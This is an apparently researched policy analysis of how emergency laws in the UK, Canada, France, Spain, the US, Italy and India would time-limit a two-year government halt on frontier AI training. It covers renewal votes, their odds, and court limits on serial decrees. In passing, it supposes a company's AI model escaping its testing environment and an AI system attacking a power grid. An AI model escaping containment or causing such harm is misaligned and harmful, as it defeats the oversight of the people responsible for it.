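Under section 28, if either House of Parliament is not due to sit within five days of emergency regulations being made, again counting the day they are made, its Speaker must arrange for it to meet within that time. If Parliament is prorogued, meaning that its session has formally ended and the next has not begun, the monarch must summon it by proclamation.

The five days date from the Emergency Powers Act 1920, which the 2004 Act replaced. When a Commons committee examined the bill in February 2004, the Conservative MP Patrick Mercer suggested that 48 hours might suit an emergency better. The minister, Douglas Alexander, replied that the government had followed the 1920 Act and that he would be happy to consider the point (TheyWorkForYou's transcript of the debate, *Clause 27*, 2004), but Parliament kept the five days.

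Section 28 does not cover the period when Parliament is dissolved for a general election and there is no Commons to approve the regulations. The 30-day limit would still apply, but it is unclear how the seven-day limit would work, because it starts only when a minister lays the regulations before Parliament.

### One halt order, day by day

Suppose a minister makes regulations halting frontier AI training on Monday 1 March 2027, while Parliament is sitting. The regulations take effect at once, and the minister lays them before Parliament the next day.

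| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 1 March | The minister makes the regulations and companies must stop training. The 30 days begin. |
| 2 | Tuesday 2 March | The minister lays the regulations before Parliament. The seven days begin. |
| 5 | Friday 5 March | If either House had been away, this would be the last day for it to meet. |
| 8 | Monday 8 March | Last day for the Commons and the Lords to approve the regulations. |
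| 9 | Tuesday 9 March | Companies can resume training if either House has failed to approve. Otherwise the halt continues. |
| 10 to 29 | 10 to 29 March | The two Houses can end or amend the halt if both agree. The government prepares a new order. |
| 30 | Tuesday 30 March | Last day of the halt. A new order has to be ready by midnight to avoid a gap. |
| 31 | Wednesday 31 March | Companies can resume training unless a new order is in force. |

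The seven days include a weekend, so both Houses have five working days to debate a measure that could stop an industry's most valuable work. They would have to do the same for every new order.

The government would also have to choose when to make the second order. In 2027, Easter Monday falls on 29 March, so the first order would expire while Parliament was probably in recess. If the government waited until 30 March, the second order would run until 28 April, adding only 29 days to the halt because its first day would overlap with the first order's last. If either House was not due back by Saturday 3 April, its Speaker would have to recall it by then.

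To avoid a recall, the government could make the second order on Wednesday 24 March and try to get both votes before the recess. That order would then lapse on 22 April, because the unused days of the first order do not carry over. Over a long halt, losing days this way would slightly increase the number of renewals.

### Clocks in other laws

The table compares the UK Act with Canada's Emergencies Act, two French regimes, Spain's state of alarm, the US National Emergencies Act and the emergency laws of four American states. The French regimes are a 1955 state-of-emergency law and Article 16 of the constitution, which gives the president exceptional powers in the gravest crises. Canada's Act sets a different time limit for each of four types of emergency. The UK time limits apply to the regulations themselves, while most of the others apply to the declaration that regulations or orders depend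 on.

| Law | First period | Who must approve | Length of each extension | Overall cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Civil Contingencies Act | 30 days | Both Houses, within seven days of laying | Up to 30 days, by a new order that both Houses approve | None |
| Canada, public order emergency | 30 days | Government declares; either House can reject | Up to 30 days, on the same terms | None |
| Canada, international emergency | 60 days | As above | Up to 60 days | None |
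| Canada, public welfare emergency | 90 days | As above | Up to 90 days | None |
| Canada, war emergency | 120 days | As above | Up to 120 days | None |
| France, 1955 law | 12 days | Government declares; Parliament must pass a law to go further | Whatever that law sets | None |
| France, Article 16 | No fixed period | Nobody; the president must consult others first | No extension needed | None |
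| Spain, state of alarm | Up to 15 days | Government declares; the Congress of Deputies must authorise any extension | Not fixed in the constitution | None |
| US, National Emergencies Act | One year | Nobody | One year, by the president's notice | None |
| Texas | 30 days | Nobody; the governor renews | 30 days | None |
| Florida | 60 days | Nobody; the governor renews | 60 days | None |
| Pennsylvania | 21 days | Governor declares; the legislature must approve any extension | Whatever the legislature sets | None |
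| California | No fixed period | Nobody | No extension needed | None |

Emergency powers often last only weeks at first. Of the 13 first periods, six are 30 days or less, four are between 60 and 120 days, one is a year, and two are not fixed. The Cato Institute's proposed 14-day limit for AI emergencies would be among the shortest, close to the French and Spanish limits.

None of these laws caps the total length of an emergency, though some legislators have set caps for lower levels of government. Since 2021, Florida has limited many city and county emergency orders to 42 days in total, although the governor can renew a statewide emergency indefinitely.

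With no cap, who decides on renewal matters more than how long the first period lasts. Texas and the United Kingdom both have 30-day limits, but the Texas governor can renew a disaster declaration alone. The Texas legislature can end a declaration by passing a law, but it normally meets for only 140 days every two years, and only the governor can call it back in between. A governor who wanted to keep an emergency going would have to do little more than sign a new proclamation every 30 days.

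Florida's governor can also renew an emergency alone, at intervals twice as long. The state legislature can end the emergency by a concurrent resolution, which must pass both chambers but doesn't need the governor's signature.

Pennsylvania has the strictest rule of the four states. Once a declaration's 21 days run out, the governor also cannot issue a new one based on the same or substantially similar facts without the legislature's approval. Under the UK Act, by contrast, ministers can make a new order in the same terms and let Parliament vote afterwards.

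A Canadian emergency declaration stays in force while Parliament debates it, whereas British emergency regulations lapse unless both Houses approve them by the deadline. The Canadian government has to put a motion to confirm the declaration before each House within seven sitting days, and the declaration ends if either House votes the motion down. A public welfare emergency, which covers disasters such as floods, disease and accidents, gives the government three times as long as a public order emergency before it has to return to Parliament.

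France's 1955 law limits a state of emergency to 12 days unless Parliament passes an Act to extend it. A single Act could in principle extend it by many months, but the Act lapses 15 days after the government resigns or the president dissolves the National Assembly.

Spain's rule is similar. The government has 15 days, and then the lower house of parliament decides whether to extend the order, though courts may limit how long an extension it can grant. Article 16 of the French constitution, by contrast, sets no deadline for ending the emergency powers. After 30 days, the head of either chamber, 60 deputies or 60 senators can ask France's Constitutional Council for a published opinion on whether the conditions for using the powers still exist. After 60 days, the Council examines the question and publishes an opinion without being asked.

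### A year at a time in Washington

The National Emergencies Act comes closest to letting an emergency last by default, but a national emergency still ends on its anniversary unless the president gives notice that it will continue. The president has to publish the notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and send it to Congress during the 90 days before the anniversary. Congress does not vote on the notice, and the president can repeat it every year.

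Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have used these notices to keep it in force for more than 45 years. The Act requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider ending an emergency, but the emergency continues if they don't. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution.

A president who relied on this Act for an AI emergency would face few deadlines during a two-year pause. But the Act itself gives the president no power to stop any activity. It makes available emergency powers in other statutes, and the president must name the ones being used. To halt frontier training, the president would need a power that covers it, and any time limit in the statute granting that power would also apply.

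### California's emergency without an end date

California's Emergency Services Act requires the governor to end a state of emergency as soon as conditions allow, but sets no deadline. The emergency continues until the governor ends it or the legislature does so by concurrent resolution.

Governor Gavin Newsom proclaimed California's Covid emergency on 4 March 2020 and ended it on 28 February 2023, after 1,091 days. A two-year pause would have fitted within that period without a renewal, with almost a year to spare. But the state lifted most of its limits on businesses in June 2021, so the declaration's length is a poor guide to how long those limits lasted. A training halt would have to remain just as strict until its last day, whereas the orders under a declaration can become fewer and milder while it stays in force.

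### Whether the British limits will change

The Cabinet Office asked for views on the UK Act between 14 July and 4 October 2026, as part of a review due in 2027. Its Call for Views sets out the seven-day and 30-day limits and concludes that emergency regulations "at most provide a temporary legislative solution". The questions on Part 2 cover the legal conditions for using the powers and the arrangements for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but not whether either limit should change. Respondents could raise the time limits only under a final question, which invited any other comments in up to 250 words.

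The UK's public inquiry into Covid-19 had prompted some of these questions. It recommended that the government review Part 2 and consider using it as an interim framework early in a serious emergency, until Parliament passes more specific legislation with appropriate safeguards. Under that plan, a 30-day limit might be acceptable, because the regulations would only need to last until the new law was ready. The limit would also put pressure on ministers to write that law quickly.

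The time limits did not come up in the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) either. On 16 July, Baroness Helic asked the security minister, Dame Angela Eagle, and a senior Cabinet Office official, Roger Hargreaves, which gaps in the law needed new legislation. Eagle thought Part 1 of the Act, which covers local emergency planning, worked well, and said the government had an open mind about the review. Hargreaves traced the emergency powers back to the 1920 Act and said the exercise was not about "ripping up the primary legislation and starting again".

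The National Resilience Committee published *Are we ready?* (2026) on 16 November. Its main recommendations include a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, an annual statement to Parliament by the prime minister, and a legal duty on companies and public bodies to run regular stress tests. None of them concerns how long emergency regulations last. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the government would review the recommendations, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks*.

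The Cabinet Office promised to respond to the Call for Views within 12 weeks of its closing, so by 27 December 2026. Even if the review recommends longer limits, ministers could not introduce them by regulation, because emergency regulations may not amend Part 2. Parliament would have to pass an Act. A government that already wanted to halt AI training for two years would have little reason to ask Parliament for longer emergency limits when it could ask for an AI law instead.

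Hargreaves did mention a possible change that could matter more for AI than a longer time limit. He told the National Resilience Committee that officials were looking at businesses whose decisions make sense for them but could lead to an emergency for others, and asking whether the government needed a power to step in, much as environmental law lets it act against pollution. He did not mention AI, and the work was still exploratory. But if Parliament created such a power in ordinary law, the 30-day limit in section 26 would not apply to it.

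## How many renewals would a two-year halt need, and are renewals usually granted?

A two-year halt under the UK's 30-day limit would need 25 sets of emergency regulations, because 730 divided by 30 is a little over 24. The first set starts the halt and the other 24 renew it. Both Houses must approve each set, which makes 50 votes. If each new set overlaps the last by a day to avoid a gap, the total rises to 26 sets and 52 votes.

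The halt lasts the full two years only if Parliament approves every set. If each set passes both Houses with probability *p*, and the result of one round does not affect the next, the chance of getting through *n* rounds is *p*ⁿ. The table shows this chance for three lengths of order. Its last column gives the *p* a government would need for a 90 percent chance of reaching day 730.

| Length of each order | Approvals needed | *p* = 0.99 | *p* = 0.98 | *p* = 0.95 | *p* needed for 90% |
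|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 25 | 78% | 60% | 28% | 99.6% |
| 90 days | 9 | 91% | 83% | 63% | 98.8% |
| One year | 2 | 98% | 96% | 90% | 94.9% |

A government that wins 95 percent of its votes and needs a new approval every month would probably lose the halt by the fourteenth approval, a little over a year in. Requiring both Houses to approve lowers the odds further. If each House approves with a probability of 99 percent, each set of regulations passes with a probability of 98 percent, and the halt has a 60 percent chance of lasting two years.

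The comparison between the rows is slightly biased against the short clocks, because legislators will probably grant a month more readily than a year. Still, under a yearly clock, each vote needs only an 88 percent chance of passing to give the halt the same 78 percent chance of lasting two years as a monthly clock at *p* = 0.99.

### Votes are not independent

The same members vote each month, mostly along the same party lines and on much the same evidence, so a government that won in March will usually win in April. The formula assumes the votes are independent, so for any given average chance of approval, it underestimates the chance that every renewal passes.

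For example, suppose there is an even chance that the government has a solid majority and wins every vote, and an even chance that it has a shaky one and a 90 percent chance of winning each vote. Its chance of winning the first vote is 95 percent, and its chance of winning all 25 is 54 percent. That is almost twice the 28 percent in the table, because a government with a solid majority faces no risk of losing at any renewal.

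Assuming that *p* stays the same causes an error in the other direction. If the chance of approval started at 99 percent and fell by half a percentage point each round, it would still be 87 percent in the last round, but the chance of winning all 25 would be 16 percent. Support could fall gradually like this as the incident behind the halt recedes and the costs accumulate. It could also fall suddenly after an election, and a two-year halt in the United States would almost always span a congressional one. Winning the first six votes would therefore be strong evidence about the seventh but much weaker evidence about the twentieth.

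### What happens if nobody votes

If no one acts, a halt with an expiry date ends, while an open-ended one continues. This difference matters most when the people who have to agree are divided.

In the United States, a new law normally needs the approval of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president. Each can want the halt to continue or to end, which gives eight combinations. In two of them all three agree, and an expiry date makes no difference. In the other six, no bill passes unless Congress overrides a veto, which is rare. Without a new law, the halt ends if it has an expiry date and continues if it doesn't.

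Developers who want to resume training would therefore much prefer an expiry date, and a monthly one would give them 25 chances to end the halt. A company that might be able to resume next month also has good reason to keep its researchers and chips together, which would make a lapse more damaging.

Not every developer would want the halt to lapse, because a company with the best model when training stops would keep its lead for as long as the halt lasted.

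Supporters of a pause would gain from an open-ended law for the same reasons that developers would lose. A government that no longer had a good case for the halt would gain too, since it could leave the halt in place without ever defending it. An expiry date also gives power to legislators with no strong view about AI, because a government that badly needs their votes will make concessions on other issues to get them.

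### Renewals that became routine

British governments have renewed emergency regulations month after month. The Emergency Powers Act 1920 limited a proclamation of emergency to one month but let the government issue another before the month ended, according to a proclamation printed in The Gazette (1926), the state's official journal. The government used the Act against the general strike of May 1926. The strike ended after nine days, but the regulations and a dispute in the coal industry both continued into the autumn.

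On 30 July the Home Secretary, Sir William Joynson-Hicks, told the Commons that he had come to make the same speech as in each of the three previous months, according to Hansard (1926), the official record of debates. The government had stopped moving the formal address to the King that went with such requests, because this was only a renewal. Major Colfox, a government supporter, doubted that the regulations were still necessary, apart from those on coal sales, but said he would not oppose them. The opposition lawyer Sir Henry Slesser complained that the regulations dated from a much wider strike, according to Hansard.

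Joynson-Hicks made his eighth request on 26 November, when nearly half of the miners were back at work. The Act allowed regulations "for securing the essentials of life to the community" (Legislationline, *Emergency Powers Act of the United Kingdom (1920)*). A member asked whether these essentials were really at stake. Joynson-Hicks answered that he wanted the regulations "purely as a matter of precaution", though he later said that some danger to the coal supply remained (Hansard). The government won the vote to end the debate by 190 to 76 and the main vote by 193 to 76 (Hansard).

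France came closer to the length of a two-year halt, with a state of emergency that lasted 719 days. President François Hollande declared it on the night of the Paris attacks in November 2015, and it ended on 1 November 2017. Parliament extended it six times, by between two and about seven months each time, so the government needed far fewer votes than the 25 rounds a monthly limit would require. The National Assembly's rapporteur, Didier Paris, opened his report on the sixth extension with a section on how the emergency had become lasting.

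The French emergency nearly ended much earlier. On 14 July 2016 Hollande said that he would let it lapse later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, and Parliament extended the emergency for six months. A training halt could gain support in the same way if deployed models kept causing serious incidents. But if the halt worked, there would be no new, more dangerous models to cause them, and the government would have to justify each renewal with increasingly old evidence.

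The government requested the sixth extension to give Parliament time to examine a permanent counter-terrorism law, according to the Sénat, the upper house. In September, a group of opposition deputies proposed another year, to November 2018, in *Amendement N° CL7* (Larrivé, Ciotti and colleagues, 2017), but the Assembly rejected it. The emergency ended once the permanent law was in place, and that law contained versions of the main emergency powers. Its first four articles drew on measures used during the emergency, such as closing places of worship, as the think tank Terra Nova points out in *État d'urgence, terrorisme et sécurité intérieure* (2018).

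South Africa's national state of disaster over Covid could be extended month by month without a vote. The government declared it in March 2020, and it was due to lapse on 15 June 2020, according to BusinessTech's *South Africa’s state of disaster extended as it passes the two-year mark* (2022). The responsible minister, Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, then extended it one month at a time until 15 April 2022. That makes 22 extensions, close to the 24 monthly renewals that a two-year halt would need.

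The South African government made each extension by publishing a short notice in the official gazette. In the last one, *Extension of a National State of Disaster (COVID-19)* (2022), it cited the need to continue "augmenting the existing legislation and contingency arrangements". By then, political parties and members of the public were calling for the state of disaster to end, as Engineering News reported in *National State of Disaster extended to April 15* (2022). Dlamini-Zuma terminated it in April, a few days before it would have lapsed, but the government kept some of the regulations in force.

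Renewal is no less automatic in Israel, where the intervals are longer. The Knesset can renew the state of emergency once a year, and *Permanent Emergency*, an essay on the design of emergency constitutions, describes renewal there as "routine rather than exceptional".

These cases suggest that a legislature that has approved an emergency measure once will usually approve it again. We can't tell from them whether the chance of approval, *p*, is nearer to 99 percent or 95 percent, a difference that matters a great deal over 25 rounds. Britain's eight approvals and France's six make 14 without a refusal, but a run that long would happen about half the time if votes were independent and *p* were 95 percent. Governments also choose when to ask, and one that expects to lose may let its measure lapse without a vote.

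### Renewals that failed

Three American surveillance powers expired on 15 March 2020, after Congress extended them repeatedly from 2005. They let investigators obtain business records, follow a suspect who changed phones, and watch a foreign suspect with no known link to a foreign government or group. Most members of Congress wanted to keep them. The House passed a renewal on 11 March by 278 votes to 136. The Senate passed a 77-day extension the day after the powers expired, but the House never took it up. In May the Senate passed an amended version of the House bill by 80 votes to 16, so the House had to vote again. President Trump threatened a veto, and House leaders dropped the bill.

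Both chambers had voted by large majorities to renew the powers, but never for the same text. The law softened the effect of the lapse by letting investigators keep using the powers in investigations that had already begun, but a training halt that lapsed would have no similar protection.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks, had even broader support, but it expired at the end of September 2025. The House had passed an extension in a government funding bill, but that bill failed in the Senate because of a spending dispute, and the government shut down. Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the committee responsible for the law, blocked attempts to renew it separately. Congress revived it on 12 November, after a lapse of about six weeks, but only until the end of January.

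Six weeks without legal protection probably made companies more cautious about sharing information, but they could resume afterwards. A six-week gap in a training halt would be much harder to undo.

Canada's House of Commons voted 159 to 124 in February 2007 against extending the powers of preventive arrest and compulsory questioning in terrorism cases, and both lapsed. The police had hardly used them. The Conservative government wanted to keep them but had no majority. Parliament brought both powers back in 2013.

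The main difference between these cases and the routine renewals seems to be how many people could block a vote. Joynson-Hicks belonged to a government with a large majority, and Dlamini-Zuma needed no vote. The French government faced an opposition majority in the Sénat, but the two sides largely agreed about terrorism. In Washington, agreement on the substance wasn't enough, because one senator or an unrelated quarrel about spending could use up the time available for a vote. A two-year halt that depended on monthly votes would therefore be much more likely to last in the British Parliament under a majority government than in Congress. If it depended on a minister's signature, as in South Africa, the need for 25 rounds would hardly matter.

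### Whether renewal brings real review

A renewal vote can be useful even if the government always wins it. Jacob Gersen, an American legal scholar, argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that a legislature facing a new and poorly understood risk can do better by deciding in stages, because it can use what it has learned since the first vote. An executive that must come back for approval also has to hand over information it might otherwise keep. These advantages depend on there being something new to learn, and there might be little after 30 days. During a two-year halt, legislators would probably learn more from four serious reviews than from 25 hurried ones.

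John Ip's *Sunset Clauses and Counterterrorism Legislation* (2013) compared counter-terrorism laws and found that their sunset clauses had a mixed record. Some prompted legislators to examine the powers closely, while others led to thin debate and routine renewal.

In Britain in 1926, members of Parliament never voted down a renewal of the emergency regulations, but they made Joynson-Hicks account for the regulations every month. In July he reported 77 cases under four of them. In November he reported 511 prosecutions in one month, 175 of which had ended in acquittal or discharge. The opposition calculated that police had suppressed 21 meetings in almost six months, then 63 in the three or four weeks after he wrote to chief constables in October. After one member appealed to him, Joynson-Hicks took the power to ban meetings away from chief constables and said he would use it only on his own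 responsibility. The monthly votes brought out these figures and probably led to the concession, at a time when the police were using the regulations more and the original reason for them had faded.

A deadline can also prevent review. The Revue Politique et Parlementaire reports that in December 2016 the French Sénat passed the fifth extension unchanged so that it would take effect before the fourth ran out. Any amendment would have sent the bill back to the Assembly and risked a gap. Supporters of a training halt would face the same pressure each month. They might think a threshold was badly drafted and still vote for it unchanged, because companies could resume training if the halt lapsed while the two Houses argued.

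The House of Commons normally allows 90 minutes to debate regulations of this kind, or 37.5 hours for 25 sets. In the 2004 committee on the Civil Contingencies Bill, opposition members asked to exempt emergency regulations from the 90-minute rule. Alexander, the minister, accepted that 90 minutes was unlikely to be enough and promised that the government would provide appropriate time, but he refused to write this into the rules (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 26*, 2004). A government might well keep that promise for the first set of regulations but would have less reason to do so for the fifteenth. In September 1926, five months into that year's emergency, the Commons was still debating the regulations at length, with a debate that ran to more than 40,000 words and four votes (Hansard, *Commons Sitting of 28 September 1926*).

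### Rising majorities

Some people think renewal should become harder as an emergency goes on. The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed such a scheme in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for two months. The next two-month renewal would need 60 percent, the one after that 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent.

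Applied to a two-year halt, with 14 days for the executive and 60 days for each extension, the scheme would work like this:

| Days of the halt | Support needed | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 14 | None | 0 |
| 15 to 74 | Simple majority | 1 |
| 75 to 134 | 60% | 1 |
| 135 to 194 | 70% | 1 |
| 195 to 730 | 80% | 9 |

The legislature would vote 12 times, about half as often as under the UK Act, but renewals would need an 80 percent majority for almost three-quarters of the halt. In the US Congress, 21 senators or 88 members of the House could end it by voting against renewal. Britain's emergency regulations of 1926 would have fallen short of that majority. The Commons approved the eighth set almost seven months into the emergency, with 72 percent of the votes.

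Ackerman designed the scheme for the aftermath of terrorist attacks, when governments might detain people without trial. In a follow-up essay, *This Is Not a War*, he was concerned with the "permanent and broad-scale destruction of fundamental rights". It makes sense to let one-fifth of legislators restore normal law when that is the danger. A halt on frontier training restricts a few companies and leaves most people's liberties alone, so the case for such a strong veto is weaker. If the danger from training is real, the veto could also do harm, because one-fifth of legislators could end a halt that the other four-fifths still thought necessary. But companies would find it very hard to portray a halt that had kept 80 percent support for six months as an abuse of emergency powers.

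South Africa's constitution has a milder version. The National Assembly can extend a state of emergency once by a simple majority of its members, for up to three months, and every later extension needs 60 percent. The government did not need those votes during the pandemic, because it declared a state of disaster under an ordinary statute instead. A government that expected to lose a vote on a training halt might also look for a statute with an easier renewal rule.

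### A cap on the total

British legislators considered a simpler limit. In the 2004 committee, the Conservative MP Oliver Heald moved an amendment under which any series of emergency regulations would lapse after 90 days and the government could make no new ones for the same emergency. To continue, it would need an Act of Parliament. The Liberal Democrat Richard Allan wanted to go further and remove the power to make a second set of regulations. He argued that approval every 30 days was a weak check, since a government with a majority would get it every time. Both men thought Parliament could legislate quickly enough, and Allan cited the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, a long and contentious law passed in about a month.

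Alexander replied that the government had considered a limit and rejected it as "arbitrary and inflexible", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 25* (2004). He said an emergency might outlast the cap by only a few days or weeks, which would hardly justify passing an Act. Another might last longer than first expected, leaving the government too little time to legislate before its regulations lapsed. He also relied on the legal conditions that each new set of regulations must meet and on the vote every 30 days. He said that under the 1920 Act, by contrast, monthly proclamations could keep regulations in force without further approval by Parliament, but the votes of 1926 suggest that he was wrong. Heald asked whether he wanted a country where such regulations could continue "for years with no end date in sight". The committee rejected the cap by nine votes to seven.

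Alexander's objections are much stronger for a flood than for a planned pause. A government that intended from the first day to halt training for two years could not claim that the emergency had lasted longer than expected. Under Heald's cap, it would have 90 days to pass an Act covering the remaining 640 days.

The cap would also have let opponents end the halt by delaying the bill until day 90, without challenging the emergency regulations. The halt would then have ended even if a majority in both Houses wanted to continue it, much as the American surveillance powers lapsed in 2020.

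Heald's wording barred new regulations only "in respect of the emergency", which left one way around the limit. If a different company's model escaped its testing environment on day 80, ministers could have argued that this was a new emergency and started another 90 days. Pennsylvania's rule deals with this more directly by barring a new declaration on substantially similar facts, though a court might still have to decide whether two AI incidents are similar enough.

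## Do courts let an emergency measure be renewed again and again?

The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* sets no limit on remaking emergency regulations, so any limit would have to come from a judge, and no British judge has yet considered the question. But courts in Italy, India, Spain, Michigan and Wisconsin have ruled against governments that kept emergency measures in force, mostly because the legislature no longer had a say.

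The argument against serial renewal is that a government may make law alone in a crisis only because the legislature, which normally makes law, cannot act in time. After several months, the legislature has had time to act. If it has passed nothing, it may have decided against such a law, and a government that keeps renewing its order overrides that decision. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly when it ended a pandemic ban on evictions in 2021.

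But a danger doesn't shrink because legislators are slow to act. Where a statute allows unlimited renewal, as the British one does, the legislature has also arguably agreed to repeated renewals in advance.

### Section 21 in month twelve

If a government halted frontier training on 1 March 2027 and each new set of regulations took effect just as the last expired, it would need a thirteenth set on 24 February 2028. Section 21 would again require that an emergency exists or is about to occur, and that the regulations are necessary and urgently needed.

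Showing that there is an emergency might be the easiest part. Section 19 defines one as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare, to the environment or, through war or terrorism, to security. An event or situation threatens human welfare if it "may cause" loss of life, damage to property, or disruption of energy supplies, communications or health services. An AI system that could attack a power grid fits the list, and a "situation" can last a long time.

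Under section 21, regulations can count as necessary if relying on an existing law would risk serious delay, or if that law "might be insufficiently effective". Companies might argue that regulations cannot be necessary once Parliament has had a year to pass an AI law, but the wording gives this argument limited support because the test considers only laws that already exist. If Parliament did pass an AI law during the halt and gave a regulator power to stop training, the test would be harder for ministers to meet, because they would have to argue that the regulator's power might not work well enough.

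The companies would do better to challenge the claim of urgency. By February 2028 the government would have known about the danger for a year, and the only new deadline would be the expiry of its own previous order. If that expiry were enough to make the need urgent, the government could always justify another order, and the urgency requirement would never prevent a renewal. The companies could also argue that an emergency cannot be "about to occur" for twelve months.

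Ministers would answer that section 21 concerns the need on the day they sign. On 24 February the chips would still be in place, the companies would still want to train, and large runs could start the next morning. If one of those runs might produce a system that kills people, the need to stop it is urgent, whoever is to blame for the lack of a permanent law. Ministers could also say that the age of the evidence proves little, because the halt itself prevents new incidents.

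The companies' argument seems the better reading of the word "urgent", but a judge would decide only whether the minister could reasonably be satisfied that the conditions held. British judges gave ministers wide discretion on such questions during the pandemic. In December 2020 the Court of Appeal rejected the businessman Simon Dolan's challenge to the first lockdown regulations, and treated the balance between health and other interests as a political judgment for ministers who answer to Parliament. Those regulations rested on public health law, so ministers had not needed to meet section 21. Even so, a government with recent expert evidence and an AI bill before Parliament would probably survive a challenge in month twelve, though it might lose if it had only repeated its first statement at each renewal.

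Parliament's approval of emergency regulations would help the government in court, but judges can still quash them because a resolution of both Houses is not an Act. Anyone making emergency regulations must also have regard to the importance of ensuring that Parliament and the senior courts can deal with challenges to the regulations.

### Decrees that parliament never approved

Italy's government kept a set of waste rules in force for more than two and a half years by reissuing them about every two months. The Italian constitution lets the government make decree-laws in extraordinary cases of necessity and urgency, but a decree loses its effect from the beginning if Parliament doesn't convert it into an ordinary law within 60 days. The government issued the first waste decree in January 1994. By October 1996, Parliament had not converted it or any of its successors, and the latest was still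 in force.

The case came from a magistrate in Macerata, who was trying a woman for transporting and storing other people's waste without a regional permit. One clause in the decrees exempted some such offences from punishment. Italy's Corte costituzionale struck that clause down in *Sentenza 360/1996* (1996).

The judges gave three main reasons. Reissuing a decree postpones a deadline that the constitution treats as absolute. It also makes the word "extraordinary" meaningless, because the government keeps relying on the reasons it gave for the first decree. Third, it weakens the penalty for missing the deadline, since people come to expect parliament to validate the whole chain of decrees. The judges were especially worried about criminal law and fundamental rights, where nobody could tell how long a reissued rule would last or whether parliament would eventually adopt it.

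This is close to the companies' argument about urgency, and the Corte costituzionale addressed the government's best reply to it. A government may issue a new decree on the same subject if the content is substantially different or if it has new and extraordinary reasons. Parliament's delay in converting the previous decree cannot be one of those reasons. On this approach, an Italian government could renew a training halt after another serious AI incident that gave it an independent reason to act, but not just because the old halt was running out.

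The judges also said that parliament can fix the defect by passing a conversion law, because it then adopts the government's rules as its own. British emergency regulations would fall between a converted decree and an unconverted one, because both Houses approve them, but by resolution rather than by Act. The Italian reasoning applies most directly to British ministers who remake regulations that one House has just refused to approve, because the Italian judges prohibited almost exactly that.

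India's Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Krishna Kumar Singh v. State of Bihar*, which seven judges decided in January 2017. An Indian government can issue an ordinance while the legislature is not in session, but the ordinance lapses six weeks after the legislature meets again. From 1989 to 1992, the state of Bihar used a series of ordinances to take over more than 400 private Sanskrit schools, and never put any of the ordinances before the state legislature. When the last one lapsed, teachers went to court, claiming they had become government employees and were owed salaries.

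They lost. The majority held that the ordinances had created no lasting rights and that reissuing an ordinance to avoid the legislature was a fraud on the constitution. The judges disagreed about whether a government must always lay an ordinance before the legislature. The legal publisher SCC Online reports that the chief justice left that question open but still found that repeated reissue was not allowed. The objection to serial renewal therefore did not depend on Bihar's failure to lay the ordinances before the legislature.

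Rulings of this kind have had mixed effects. In 1986, India's Supreme Court condemned Bihar's habit of reissuing ordinances and noted that the central government had never done the same. PRS Legislative Research's *The ordinance route is bad, repromulgation worse* reports that the central government later took up the practice too. The government issued one ordinance on securities law three times in 2013 and 2014, and reissued another on land acquisition twice in 2015. Even after the 2017 judgment, it reissued a lapsed ordinance on air quality around Delhi in April 2021. Italy's ruling worked better. Governments there gradually stopped reissuing lapsed decrees, though they remained keen on decree-laws in general, according to a passage that Fiumicelli and Tarchi (2016) quote from the jurist Franco Modugno.

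### When is it the same emergency?

American courts have faced cases in which a governor ended one emergency and declared another. Wisconsin law limits a state of emergency to 60 days unless the legislature extends it. Governor Tony Evers declared one over Covid in March 2020 and let it end in May. He declared another in July, when infections were rising, and more in September, November and January. On 4 February 2021 the legislature revoked the latest declaration, and Evers issued a new one the same day.

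In *Fabick v. Evers*, decided on 31 March 2021, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled 4–3 against Governor Evers. He argued that each of his emergency declarations responded to new conditions, such as a surge in cases. The majority held that the cause was the same virus throughout, and that the governor could not declare a new emergency for the same cause to get past the 60-day limit. After 60 days, the legislature had to decide how to deal with a continuing problem. The dissenters thought the facts behind each declaration were different enough to support a new one, and that the statute did not forbid it.

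A British judge could not simply adopt the majority's reasoning, because the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* expressly allows new regulations to be made and Wisconsin's law had no similar provision.

Under a law like Wisconsin's, a government that wanted a long training halt would face a trade-off in how it described the danger. To stop every company, it would have to say that frontier training in general is dangerous, and any later incident would then look like part of the same emergency. If it instead declared an emergency over one company's escaped model, a second company's escape might count as a new emergency, but the first declaration would hardly justify stopping the rest of the industry.

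Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, tried to rely on two statutes at once. A 1976 law let her declare an emergency for 28 days, after which the legislature had to approve any extension. A 1945 law had no time limit. The legislature extended her Covid emergency to 30 April 2020 and then refused to extend it again. She ended the emergency that day and immediately declared it again under both laws. Medical providers whose non-urgent work her orders had stopped sued in federal court, and the judge referred the state-law questions to the Michigan Supreme Court.

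All seven justices agreed in October 2020 that the governor could not use the 1976 law after 30 April, because the 28-day limit would mean nothing if a governor could end an emergency and redeclare it on the same facts. The court then struck down the 1945 law by four votes to three. The majority held that this law gave the legislature's power to the governor, because it let her make rules on almost any subject for as long as she thought the emergency lasted, guided only by the words "reasonable" and "necessary". The dissenters replied that courts had accepted equally loose standards in other statutes.

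The Cato Institute complains that the limits states imposed during and after Covid came too late and were needlessly partisan, because governors had already used the powers. The Michigan ruling suggests another risk of waiting for a crisis to set limits. A court could end a training halt in a single day by finding the old, open-ended statute behind it unconstitutional, even though such a halt would look safer than one that needed monthly votes. The majority considered the duration and breadth of the governor's power together, so a statute that gave a governor indefinite power over only large training runs would have a better chance of surviving than one that covered all economic life.

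### One long extension instead of many short ones

A legislature could avoid serial renewal by approving a long period at the start. Spain's Congress of Deputies did this on 29 October 2020, when it extended a Covid state of alarm for six months, from 9 November to 9 May 2021. More than 50 deputies from the right-wing party Vox challenged the extension, arguing that the constitution's 15-day limit on the government's first declaration also applied to each extension, and that six months was disproportionate.

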